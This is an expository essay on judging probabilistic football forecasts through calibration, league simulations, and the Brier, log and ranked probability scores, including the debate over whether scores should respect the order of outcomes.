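Hagedorn and Smith (2008), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, turned this into a game for explaining forecasts to people unfamiliar with log scores. One weather forecaster opens a casino, with odds equal to the inverse of their own probabilities, and a rival bets there. The rival's average growth works like an interest rate. If B ran the casino, the odds would be 1.25 on the home win, 8.33 on the draw and 12.50 on the away win. A would lose 44% of the bankroll after every home win, but multiply it by 2.3 after a draw and by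 3.4 after an away win. In a typical run, A's bankroll would grow by an average of 36% per match.

A forecaster can improve their log score through better calibration or by getting better at telling matches apart. In this example the whole gap is due to calibration, because A and B each repeat one forecast for every match and so neither tells matches apart. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) isolates the effect of calibration with a game between two players, one with a published forecast and one with a recalibrated version of it. After each event, the player who gave the outcome less probability pays the other the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The recalibrated player's expected winnings equal the improvement in the log score, and they come entirely from correcting the stated probabilities.

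### From matches to league tables

Calibration errors also matter outside betting. A win is worth three points and a draw one, so A's forecast of 45/28/27 gives the home side an expected 3 × 0.45 + 0.28 = 1.63 points. Over 19 home matches like this, that adds up to about 31 points. B's forecast gives 2.52 points per match, or about 48 in total.

The 17-point gap is far larger than luck would normally produce. The real total has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so a 48-point season would be exceptional. B's forecasts also understate this spread. They imply a standard deviation of only 4.3 points, which would make the average result of 31 points look almost impossible.

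Much smaller errors also add up if they are all in the same direction. Suppose a model gives one team three percentage points too much chance of winning and three too little of losing. It then overestimates the team's expected points by 0.09 per match, which comes to 3.4 points over 38 matches, more than a win is worth. If the errors were equally large but independent from match to match, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about half a point.

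League forecasters usually simulate the rest of the season. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, start from the current table, draw a result for each remaining fixture from its win, draw and loss probabilities, and add up the points. Repeating this many times gives each team's chances of winning the league, finishing in the top four or being relegated. Over three Premier League seasons, their forecasts of a team's final points and position were off by 5.5 points and 2.1 places on average. These averages measure the accuracy of the central forecasts, but they don't show whether teams given a 30% chance of finishing in the top four did so 30% of the time.

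Elvidge, in *How to Calculate League Position Probabilities*, ran a check of that kind on 152 forecasts from England's top four divisions. For forecasts made at the start of the season, a range that should contain a team's final points 80% of the time did so only 59.75% of the time. One reason is that a model that underestimates a team does so in every remaining match. Elvidge's simulations now draw a plausible strength for each team and keep it for the whole simulated season, so an error affects all of the team's matches. With this change and ratings that account for winning margins, the share rose to 81.08%. Elvidge had already used these seasons to develop the model, so the test is not completely independent.

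Forecasts can look well calibrated match by match and still produce overconfident league tables if the simulation treats their errors as unrelated.

Qualification forecasts work the same way. In 2024–25 the Champions League introduced a single table of 36 teams, with the top 24 going through. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025) estimates the number of points needed by simulating every result 10,000 times. When teams tie at the cut-off, it gives each an equal share of the chance of qualifying. Opta, Stats Perform's data brand, ran 50,000 simulations before the 2024–25 season. Arsenal's website reported that teams with 10 points reached the play-offs in 99% of them.

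When the matches were played, 10 points were not enough. Manchester City and Club Brugge went through with 11 points each, according to UEFA. Dinamo Zagreb also had 11 but missed out on goal difference, according to Flashscore's *UEFA Champions League* notes on the last round. One season can't prove the forecast wrong, but an outcome this far outside the simulations is a good reason to look for an error shared across the match probabilities. If a model gave the weakest teams too good a chance in every match, for example, its simulated tables would be too even and the cut-off too low. Running more simulations would not have fixed such an error, since each would have used the same probabilities. For similar reasons, Pitcan treats a sound season simulation as a precondition for ranking matches by how much they affect a club's survival.

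### What a reader can infer from "60%"

Most people who see a football probability never bet on it or use it in a simulation. Stats Perform supplies live probabilities to fans and broadcasters, and the Premier League shows its worldwide audience a win probability calculated by simulating the rest of the match 100,000 times. Beuoy (2026) points out in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* that these numbers are easy to misread in two opposite ways. Some people take any probability above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, so they treat 51% and 90% the same. Others conclude that a forecast above zero can never be wrong.

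If a forecaster is well calibrated, "60% for the home side" means that the home side fails to win about four such matches in ten, so a draw is not a sign of a mistake. Odds above 1/0.60, or 1.67, are then a good price, as long as the forecaster knows as much about the match as the bookmaker does. If the forecaster's 60% outcomes happen only 50% of the time, the reader will be disappointed more often than expected and won't be able to detect the error from a single match.

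A reader needs the forecaster's record as well as the probability. Steve Begg, a University of Adelaide professor who simulates Premier League seasons, published such a record in the university's *2021-22 English Premier League* (2021). It covered 40 final league positions over two seasons. Begg's probabilities were accurate above about 0.45 and underconfident below that, but 40 positions is a small sample, and they aren't independent because teams in the same league can't all finish high. For 2021–22, Begg made Manchester City the most likely champions at 29.0%, which meant a 71% chance that another club would win.

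The number of decimal places in a forecast doesn't show how accurate it is. Before the last round of the 2025–26 Champions League league phase, Sports Illustrated's *Supercomputer Predicts Final 2025–26 Champions League Table With One Matchday Left* gave Olympiacos a 56.83% chance of staying in the play-off places. With 50,000 simulations, random variation alone would move such a figure by about 0.2 percentage points from one set of runs to the next. The error from the match probabilities could be much larger.

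A rough probability can be more useful than a pick. Roulston and Smith give the example of gritting a road. If gritting costs C and an ungritted road that freezes costs L, gritting is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above C/L. A football fan might face the same choice about a non-refundable hotel room that costs €60 now and will cost €200 once the team has qualified. Booking now is worthwhile if the chance of qualifying is above 30%. At 40%, the top pick is that the team will go out, so a fan who acted on the pick would wrongly decide not to book. Roulston (2006) found experimental evidence in weather forecasting that people without special training decide better when they have quantitative information about uncertainty.

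### Where the argument does not apply

Calibration is largely irrelevant to picking winners. In a pool or a contest that counts correct picks, B does as well as A. Choosing the five safest matches out of ten requires only a reliable ranking of the favourites, which an overconfident forecaster can still provide.

The exemption ends as soon as a pick has a price, as at a bookmaker's, because the tipster then needs to know whether the chance is worth it. This is true even with a fixed stake. Kelly's example is a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and no reinvestment. He should ignore the growth rule and put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, which he can find only by multiplying probabilities by odds. Prizes for finishing first also change the calculation. When MacKay was leading the York contest with a few games to go, the way to protect the lead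 was to submit more cautious probabilities than the ones MacKay believed in. A forecaster still needs an honest estimate to decide how far to depart from it.

Calibration over all matches does not make a forecast safe to bet on. The base-rate forecast of 44/26/30 is calibrated over a season with stable base rates, but a bettor who used it would back nearly every outsider. If Sunderland's true chance of winning at Liverpool is 12%, the fair odds are 8.33. A bettor who used the base rate of 29.8% for an away win would expect a profit of 148% of the stake and bet 20% of the bankroll, when the true expected profit is zero.

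Better forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. A bet looks attractive when the forecast is higher than the price implies, either because the price is wrong or because the forecast is too high, so choosing attractive bets also selects the forecaster's overestimates. *JockeyBench* (2026) tested nine language models on horse racing. Seven gave their top picks too little probability overall, but all nine gave too much to the horses they chose to back. One model gave its chosen horses an average probability of 16.78%, and they won 5.21% of the time.

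## The case for strictly proper scoring rules

Suppose the home side has a 70% chance of winning in each of 50 matches and a 20% chance in each of another 50. Home sides will win about 45 of the 100. A forecaster who gives 70% to the first group and 20% to the second is calibrated, but so is one who gives every home side 45%. A calibration check can't distinguish these forecasters, although the second gives no information about which matches the home side is more likely to win.

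Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes (recalled in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating*, 2022). The method for doing this relies on randomization and, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes, needs no knowledge of how the outcomes come about. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about football. Foster and Hart still think calibration is useful, and object only to using it as a test of expertise.

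Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, which favours the first forecaster in the 100-match example, whose probabilities are further from the base rate. They illustrated the principle with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a number standing for the current state of the atmosphere and then drew the outcome at random around it. One forecaster knew the current state and another knew only the long-run spread of outcomes. Both passed the standard calibration check, but the range expected to contain the outcome 90% of the time was 3.29 units wide for the informed forecaster and 4.65 for the other.

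How sharp a calibrated forecaster can be depends on what the forecaster knows. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) states the principle as maximising sharpness, subject to calibration, given the available information. A forecaster who has seen the line-ups might divide 50 matches forecast at 70% into 25 at 80% and 25 at 60% and remain calibrated. Without the line-ups, the forecaster would have to guess which matches belonged in each group.

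The principle gives no way to compare two forecasters who are both slightly miscalibrated, which is the usual situation. If one is sharper and the other better calibrated, we need to know how much extra sharpness makes up for a given amount of miscalibration. Scoring rules settle this trade-off by giving each forecast a number once the result is known.

### Three scores

The probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win are p₁, p₂ and p₃. The result is x₁, x₂ and x₃, with 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other two.

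Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the sum of the squared gaps:

(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + (p₃ − x₃)²

The Brier score for win, draw and loss forecasts runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 2, for one who was certain and wrong. Many papers apply it to a single yes-or-no event and count only one squared error, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.20 on that scale and a score of 0.60 on the three-outcome scale may describe equally good forecasts.

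The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Its minimum is 0 and it has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an outcome that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

The ranked probability score (RPS) uses cumulative probabilities, in the order home win, draw, away win:

½ × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₁ + p₂ − x₁ − x₂)²]

The first squared gap is for a home win, and the second is for a home win or a draw. The RPS runs from 0 to 1. Of the three rules, only the RPS depends on the order of the outcomes, which is the main point of dispute in the next section.

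Lower scores are better for all three. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) and some other papers reverse the sign so that higher is better, which can confuse readers who move between papers.

Forecasters A (45/28/27) and B (80/12/8) get these scores for each possible result:

| Result | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B | RPS, A | RPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
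| Home win | 0.454 | 0.061 | 0.799 | 0.223 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Draw | 0.794 | 1.421 | 1.273 | 2.120 | 0.138 | 0.323 |
| Away win | 0.814 | 1.501 | 1.309 | 2.526 | 0.368 | 0.743 |

B does better than A on every score when the home side wins, and much worse when it doesn't. Since 45% of these matches end in a home win, 28% in a draw and 27% in an away win, we can weight the rows by those shares to get the expected scores. The last row adds a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each outcome one third:

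| | Brier score | Log score | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 45/28/27 | 0.646 | 1.069 | 0.222 | 45% |
| B: 80/12/8 | 0.830 | 1.376 | 0.302 | 45% |
| One third each | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.231 | 33% |

B is as accurate as A but does worse than the forecaster who knows nothing on all three scores. B knows which result is most likely, but its overconfidence worsens its scores more than that knowledge improves them.

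These are long-run averages. B has a 45% chance of beating A's Brier score on any single match, and about a 10% chance of still being ahead after ten matches.

### Why the true probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. McCarthy stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

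For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. Consider only the home win, and suppose that its true probability is t and the forecaster says p. The squared gap is (1 − p)² with probability t and p² with probability 1 − t, so its expected value is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t − 2tp + p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The same holds for the draw and the away win. Adding up the three gives

expected Brier score = [t₁(1 − t₁) + t₂(1 − t₂) + t₃(1 − t₃)] + [(p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + (p₃ − t₃)²]

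The first bracket depends only on the match, so the forecast cannot change it. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. It is zero if all three forecast probabilities are right and positive otherwise, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. For the 45/28/27 matches, the first bracket is 0.646. The second is zero for A and 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.19² = 0.184 for B.

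The RPS is half the sum of two squared gaps of the same kind, one for each of its yes-or-no questions, so the same algebra applies. The expected score is lowest when both cumulative probabilities are right, and these determine the win, draw and loss probabilities. The RPS is therefore strictly proper too.

The expected log score also divides into an unavoidable part and a penalty:

expected log score = −Σ t ln(t) + Σ t ln(t/p)

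where each sum runs over the three outcomes. The first term is the entropy of the result, a measure of how uncertain it is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To show that it can't be negative, we can use the fact that ln(y) is never more than y − 1 and equals it only at y = 1. With y = p/t,

Σ t ln(p/t) ≤ Σ t(p/t − 1) = Σ p − Σ t = 1 − 1 = 0

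The divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only if p = t for every outcome. B's divergence is 0.307, which equals the gap between A's and B's bankroll growth in the previous section, where each spread the whole bankroll over the three outcomes.

Gneiting and Raftery show that every strictly convex function on the possible forecasts generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. The spherical score, the third rule Diniz and colleagues used on Brazilian league matches, is also strictly proper.

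Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any error worsens the expected score, but a small error worsens it very little. If A shaded the forecast from 45/28/27 to 50/27/23, the expected Brier score would rise by 0.05² + 0.01² + 0.04² = 0.0042. The per-match difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.078, so the expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,400 matches, or more than three and a half Premier League seasons.

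### Measures that fail the test

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A and B have the same top pick, so both get 45%, although only A states the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery call accuracy the zero-one score and list it as their example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper.

Some intuitive scores are not proper. One is the linear score, which is the average probability a forecaster gave to the outcomes that happened, with higher being better. A would expect 0.45² + 0.28² + 0.27² = 0.354, while B would expect 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.12 + 0.27 × 0.08 = 0.415 and so beat A. Someone who gave the home side 100% every time would do better still, with 0.45. A forecaster judged by the linear score should therefore always exaggerate. Taking the logarithm of each probability before averaging makes the score strictly proper.

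The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. In the long run, A's ECE for home wins is zero and B's is 0.35, so ECE does detect B's miscalibration. But *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a model that ignores its inputs and gives every case the overall frequencies can also reach zero. In football, that model is the base-rate forecast.

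With a limited number of matches, the base-rate forecast can even get a lower ECE than the true probabilities. In the 100-match example, the forecaster who correctly says 70% and 20% has two groups of 50, and luck alone will move the observed frequency in each by several percentage points. This forecaster's ECE averages about 0.048. The forecaster who says 45% every time has a single group of 100, in which luck averages out better, and their ECE averages about 0.034. A forecaster can therefore lower their expected ECE by discarding information, so ECE can help to diagnose a forecast but shouldn't be used to rank forecasters.

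### Skill relative to a baseline

A Brier score of 0.62 is hard to interpret on its own, partly because it depends on how predictable the matches are. If 68/20/12 is right for Liverpool against Sunderland, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would expect a Brier score of 0.483 on matches like that one and 0.646 on the 45/28/27 matches. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of events.

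A skill score measures the improvement over a baseline forecast on the same matches:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

A forecaster who was certain and right about every match would have a skill of 100%, and one who only matched the baseline would have a skill of 0%. Under the Brier score, with a baseline of one third for each outcome, A's skill is 3% and B's is −25%.

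Diniz and colleagues used a probability of one third for each outcome as their baseline, which has a Brier score of 0.667 and a log score of 1.10. All five of their models beat it by more than chance would explain. The best model had a Brier score of 0.616 and the worst 0.635, about 8% and 5% lower than the baseline.

Much of that skill could come from the base rates alone. In Serie A, the base-rate forecast would score 0.648, which is 0.019 better than giving each outcome a probability of one third. If results in the Brazilian league were distributed in the same way, the base rates would account for more than a third of the best model's advantage and more than half of the worst model's.

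Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, argues that the baseline should be whatever we would use if the forecast were unavailable. The long-run average is often a poor choice when there is a trend. In Siegert's example, European summer temperatures had been rising, and recalibrated forecasts beat the long-run average by 0.079 kelvin on a score for continuous quantities. They beat a simple forecast based on the previous summer by only 0.043 kelvin. Home advantage in football has also been changing, so a baseline that uses old base rates makes a model look better than it is. Where bookmakers' odds are available, they are a much stronger baseline than either long-run rates or the previous season's.

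Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the baseline gives the home side a 44% chance of winning and a forecaster believes the chance is 50%. The baseline's squared error is 0.56² = 0.314 if the home side wins and 0.44² = 0.194 otherwise. The skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by the baseline's, so the forecaster's error counts for more when the home side fails to win. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected skill on this one match by reporting 38% instead of 50%.

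Murphy showed in 1973 that the incentive to hedge under a skill score fades as the number of matches grows, provided that we average each forecaster's scores over all matches before dividing one average by the other. If we instead calculate a skill score for every match and average those, the incentive remains however many matches there are.

### Splitting the score into three parts

Murphy also showed that the average squared error of a yes-or-no forecast contains separate measures of calibration and of how well the forecast tells matches apart. We can derive this split from the 100 matches by looking only at whether the home team won.

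First, collect the matches that received the same forecast. Suppose that a group's forecast was P and that home sides won a share f of its matches. The average squared error in the group is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = f(1 − f) + (P − f)²

This is the algebra from the proof of propriety, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. The last term, averaged over all matches, is the reliability. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster.

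The other term, f(1 − f), is the variance of the results within the group. The overall variance of the results is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of home wins in all 100 matches. As with any variance, we can divide it into the average variance within the groups and the variance between them. The variance between the groups is the average of (f − ō)², and Murphy called it the resolution. The within-group part is therefore the overall variance, which Murphy called the uncertainty, minus the resolution. Putting the pieces together,

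average squared error = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Home sides win 45 of the 100 matches, so the uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 for every forecaster. The first forecaster gives the home side a 70% chance in half of the matches and a 20% chance in the other half, and home sides win at those rates. Each rate is 25 percentage points from the overall 45%, so the resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 = 0.185. The forecaster who says 45% every time has zero resolution and scores 0.2475.

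An overconfident forecaster might sort the matches correctly into the same two groups but give them probabilities of 90% and 5%. The reliability term is then ½ × 0.20² + ½ × 0.15² = 0.031. The resolution is still 0.0625, because it depends on how the forecaster sorts the matches, not on the probabilities given to each group. The last row of the table shows a forecaster who gives 100% and 0%.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average squared error |
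|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.185 |
| 90% and 5% | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.216 |
| 45% and 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.065 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.250 |

The table also shows how resolution differs from sharpness. The forecasts get sharper from 70/20 to 90/5 to 100/0, but their resolution stays the same. A forecaster needs new information to increase it. The forecaster who had seen the line-ups and split the 70% group into 80% and 60% would raise the resolution to 0.0675 and lower the score to 0.180.

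Siegert explains the three terms more simply by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when that forecast was made, so that 90% becomes 70% and 5% becomes 20%. Reliability is how much this correction improves the score, here 0.216 − 0.185 = 0.031. Resolution is the difference between the scores of the corrected forecast and the base-rate forecast, and uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast.

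*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that the same split works for every strictly proper score and any number of outcomes, so it covers the three football probabilities taken together. It also shows that if one forecaster has all the information another has and more, the first has at least as much resolution under every such score. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) applies the split separately to home wins, draws and away wins in the Champions League and finds far less skill for draws than for wins.

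### Does calibration come first?

The forecaster who says 90% and 5% is badly calibrated but beats the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 45%. A rule that rejected every miscalibrated forecaster before comparing sharpness would keep the worse one. So putting calibration first can't mean treating every calibrated forecast as better than every miscalibrated one.

We can also accept some miscalibration when choosing between models, because we can often correct it afterwards. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that reliability can in principle always be corrected statistically, whereas no such correction improves resolution. Once we learn that the 90% matches are really 70% matches and the 5% matches are really 20% matches, we can relabel both groups and get a score of 0.185. Relabelling doesn't improve the constant forecaster's score, because the 45% forecast is already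 calibrated.

Foster and Hart prove that this correction works even while the forecasts are still coming in. Each time the forecaster says 90%, we replace it with the share of home wins among the earlier matches in which the forecaster said 90%. In the long run, the corrected forecast beats the original by the whole calibration part of the original's Brier score, whatever the sequence of forecasts and results. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

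The correction is much more useful for large errors than for small ones because it needs fewer earlier matches to improve the forecast. In the 70% group, a frequency estimated from n earlier matches has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. A forecaster who says 90% for this group adds 0.20² = 0.04 to the expected loss per match, so the estimated frequency is better after about six matches. A forecaster who says 73% adds only 0.0009 per match, and the estimated frequency is better only after more than 230 matches.

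Calibration comes first for someone who has to use the probability exactly as published, such as a bettor comparing it with a price. The 90% and 5% forecasts have good resolution, but a bettor can't benefit from it without a record of past forecasts and results from which to correct the probabilities.

How much miscalibration good resolution can offset also depends on the score. On squared error, the overconfident forecaster, who gives 90% and 5%, beats the constant forecaster, with 0.216 against 0.2475. On the log score, the constant forecaster does better, with 0.688 against 0.702, because the log score penalises the overconfident forecaster more heavily for the three matches in ten where the 90% favourite fails to win. The correct forecaster is best on both, as strict propriety guarantees. But that guarantee covers only comparisons with the true probabilities, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress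 that two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

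## Ranked probability score, log score or Brier score

Strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so anyone comparing models has to choose among the Brier score, the log score and the ranked probability score (RPS). In football, the argument has centred on whether, when the home side wins, a forecaster who gave most of the remaining probability to the draw should score better than one who gave it to the away side.

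### The case for respecting the order

Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argued in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* that a score for football forecasts should account for the order of the outcomes. In a lottery, they point out, a prediction of 9 is no closer to a winning number of 10 than a prediction of 49. With temperatures, a forecast of 9 degrees is closer to 10 than a forecast of 49. Football results are ordered, as temperatures are. If the home side leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win, so the draw lies between the two wins. When the home side wins, a score should therefore penalize probability on the away win more heavily than probability on the draw. Statisticians call this property sensitivity to distance, and of the three scores only the ranked probability score has it.

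Constantinou and Fenton found nine earlier studies that had scored football forecasts with an explicit rule, and none had used a rule with this property. To show the consequences, they invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, α and β, and in every match they considered α the better forecast. The table gives the figures from their published paper, as Wheatcroft (2019) quotes them in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*. Their 2011 manuscript has more extreme figures for matches 4 and 5. The last three columns show which forecast gets the better score.

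| Match | α | β | Result | Brier score | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/0/0 | 90/10/0 | Home win | α | α | α |
| 2 | 80/10/10 | 50/25/25 | Home win | α | α | α |
| 3 | 35/30/35 | 60/30/10 | Draw | α | Tie | α |
| 4 | 60/25/15 | 60/15/25 | Home win | Tie | Tie | α |
| 5 | 57/33/10 | 60/20/20 | Home win | β | β | α |

In match 4 both forecasts give the home win 60%, and they differ only in how they divide the other 40% between the draw and the away win. Both get a Brier score of 0.245 and a log score of 0.511. The RPS is 0.091 for α and 0.111 for β, because α gives the away win a lower probability.

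Constantinou and Fenton call match 5 the most controversial of the five. The home side won, and α had given that result a probability three percentage points lower than β had, yet α has the better RPS, 0.097 against 0.100. They defend this ranking with the example of a gambler who is sure the home side won't lose and so bets on "home win or draw". A bookmaker who believed α would offer fair odds of 1.11 on that bet, and one who believed β would offer 1.25. When the gambler wins, the bookmaker who believed β has to pay out more.

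*Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) uses the RPS because of this argument, as did the organizers of the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, a contest for machine-learning researchers. In *The Open International Soccer Database for Machine Learning*, Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues explain that they rejected the Brier score because it gives 60/30/10 and 60/10/30, the match 4 forecasts from the 2011 manuscript, the same score after a home win.

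### What the RPS leaves out

The RPS formula has one squared gap for the home win and one for "home win or draw". The gap for "home win or draw" is the gap for the away win with its sign reversed, so squaring gives the same number. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* therefore writes the score for one match as

RPS = ½ × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₃ − x₃)²]

The Brier score contains the same two terms plus (p₂ − x₂)², the squared error on the draw. It follows that

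RPS = ½ × (Brier score − squared error on the draw)

Apart from a factor of one half, the RPS differs from the Brier score only because it has no separate term for the draw. An error in the draw probability affects the RPS only through the errors it causes in the win and loss probabilities.

The long-run penalties show how much this matters. Suppose that a forecaster puts five percentage points of probability in the wrong place in every match. The table gives the amount this adds to the expected score:

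| Error | Brier score | RPS | RPS penalty as a share of Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points moved from home win to away win | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 1/2 |
| Five points moved from home win to draw | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 1/4 |
| Five points moved to the draw, half from each win | 0.00375 | 0.000625 | 1/6 |

The ratio of the RPS penalty to the Brier penalty is a third as large for an error in the draw probability as for an error that shifts probability from one team's win to the other's. The RPS therefore only lightly penalises a model that misjudges draws by a few percentage points every week, as independent Poisson models do.

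When a draw is impossible, the RPS is exactly the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, so there is no need to choose between them. Guan and Tung (2026) point out this equivalence in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, which forecasts a video game that cannot end in a draw. It also holds for forecasts of which side will win a cup tie after extra time and penalties.

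### One result cannot show which forecast was better

Wheatcroft published the main reply in 2021. He accepts that football results have an order but denies that a score should use it. He objects that Constantinou and Fenton name the better forecast in each of their five matches after seeing a single result, when the answer depends on the true probabilities. This applies even to match 1, where α was 100/0/0 and the home team won. If the true probabilities were 90/10/0, then β was exactly right. Over a run of such matches a draw would eventually occur, and α gave a draw zero probability.

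In match 5, α is the better forecast if the truth is 57/33/10 and β is better if it is 60/20/20. All three scores agree on this in the long run because they are strictly proper. They can disagree when the truth matches neither forecast. If it were 60/26/14, the expected log score and the expected RPS would both favour α, while the expected Brier score would narrowly favour β. Wheatcroft highlights the extreme case in which the home side is certain to win. The RPS would still favour α, even though α gave the home win a lower probability, because α put more of the remaining probability on a draw.

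He also answers the betting argument: a gambler who wants to know whether the home side will avoid defeat should score the forecasts of that yes-or-no event, since a model can be poor at separating home wins from draws but good at estimating away wins. The preference for α in match 5 is also not very stable. If α's forecast moved three percentage points from the draw to the away win, making it 57/30/13, its RPS would be 0.101 and β would score better.

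### Which score finds the true forecaster

Wheatcroft ran two simulations to test how well each score works over many results. In both, one forecaster always stated the true probabilities, and Wheatcroft counted how often each score identified that forecaster.

The first simulation used the five pairs of forecasts. In each round, a computer chose α or β with equal probability as the true distribution and drew a result from it. The perfect forecaster stated the true distribution, and the imperfect forecaster stated the other one. After n rounds, each score selected the forecaster with the better average.

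The log score was the most reliable overall. It led at almost every n in match 5 and slightly throughout match 2. In match 1 it led clearly once n was large, since a single draw rules out a forecaster who gave draws zero probability. In match 3 it led except in runs of three rounds or fewer, probably because of ties. Both forecasts in match 3 give the draw 30%, so their log scores are equal after a draw. If a coin toss settled such ties, all three scores would be right 62.5% of the time after one round.

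Match 4 produced the largest gap between the scores. The log score and the Brier score did about equally well, and the RPS fell well behind as n grew. Both forecasts give the home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence for either, and the log score and the Brier score rate them equally after one. The RPS, however, moves 0.02 in favour of α after a home win, as it does after a draw, and 0.08 in favour of β after an away win. Home wins therefore add noise to the RPS comparison without adding information. By a short calculation, the expected gap between the forecasters reaches twice its standard error after about 156 matches under the log score or the Brier score, and after about 250 under the RPS.

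For other errors, the choice of score hardly matters. Shading A's forecast from 45/28/27 to 50/27/23, the example in the previous section, mostly moves probability from loss to win. By the same standard, detecting this error takes about 1,370 matches with the Brier score, 1,350 with the RPS and 1,340 with the log score.

Wheatcroft's second simulation was closer to real football. He turned the odds on 39,343 past matches into probabilities, picked one set at random as the truth and drew a result from it. The imperfect forecast was another set, chosen at random from those within a fixed distance of the truth. When the two forecasts were very similar, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they were further apart, the Brier score and the RPS did about equally well, and the log score usually still did better.

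### Why the log score wins this test

The log score's better performance in the first simulation follows from a theorem. If matches are independent, the probability that a forecaster gives to a whole series of results, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities given to each result. The total log score is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so the forecaster with the better log score gave the actual series of results a higher probability.

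Suppose that one of two forecasters has the true probabilities and that each is equally likely to be that one. For any series of results, the best guess is the forecaster who gave that series the higher probability, which is also the one with the better log score. A rule that sometimes picks the other forecaster will be wrong more often on those series and no better on the rest. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general form of this result in 1933. No score can therefore beat the log score in the first simulation, provided that ties are split evenly. The simulations mainly show how far behind the other scores fall, from almost nothing to the 60% more matches that the RPS needs in match 4.

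The theorem requires one of the two forecasters to be perfect, and real forecasters never are. When both are imperfect, each score will eventually favour the forecaster closer to the truth by its own measure: Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score, squared distance for the Brier score, and squared errors on the home-win and away-win probabilities for the RPS. Wheatcroft acknowledges this limit and leaves the question of which imperfect forecasts we should prefer to future work. He still thinks the test is relevant, since a score that is slow to identify a perfect forecaster is unlikely to be good at identifying a useful one. That is reasonable but unproved, and it may not hold for a user who minds some errors more than others.

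### Objections to the log score

The best-known objection to the log score is that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can repair. This seems to have been an issue in the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, where the three lowest-ranked entries had average RPS values of 0.3981, 0.4515 and 0.4515. Over the 206 matches, these averages give totals of almost exactly 82, 93 and 93. A forecaster who puts 100% on one outcome every time scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each match, so the total is always a multiple of one half. These teams very likely submitted plain picks with 100% probability. The RPS still gave them finite scores and placed one above the other two, which tied, while the log score would have given all three infinitely bad scores.

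A forecaster can avoid the infinite score by never giving an outcome less than some small probability, but rare upsets still weigh heavily. If one forecaster gives an outcome 5% and another gives it 1%, their log scores differ by 1.61 if it happens. Over 280 matches, that one result shifts the gap between their average scores by 0.0057, which is almost four times the spread among several good forecasters in a later comparison. Whether this sensitivity to upsets is a fault depends on how the forecasts are used. A bettor who treats 5% chances as 1% chances will lose a lot of money on them, but a newspaper reader may not care.

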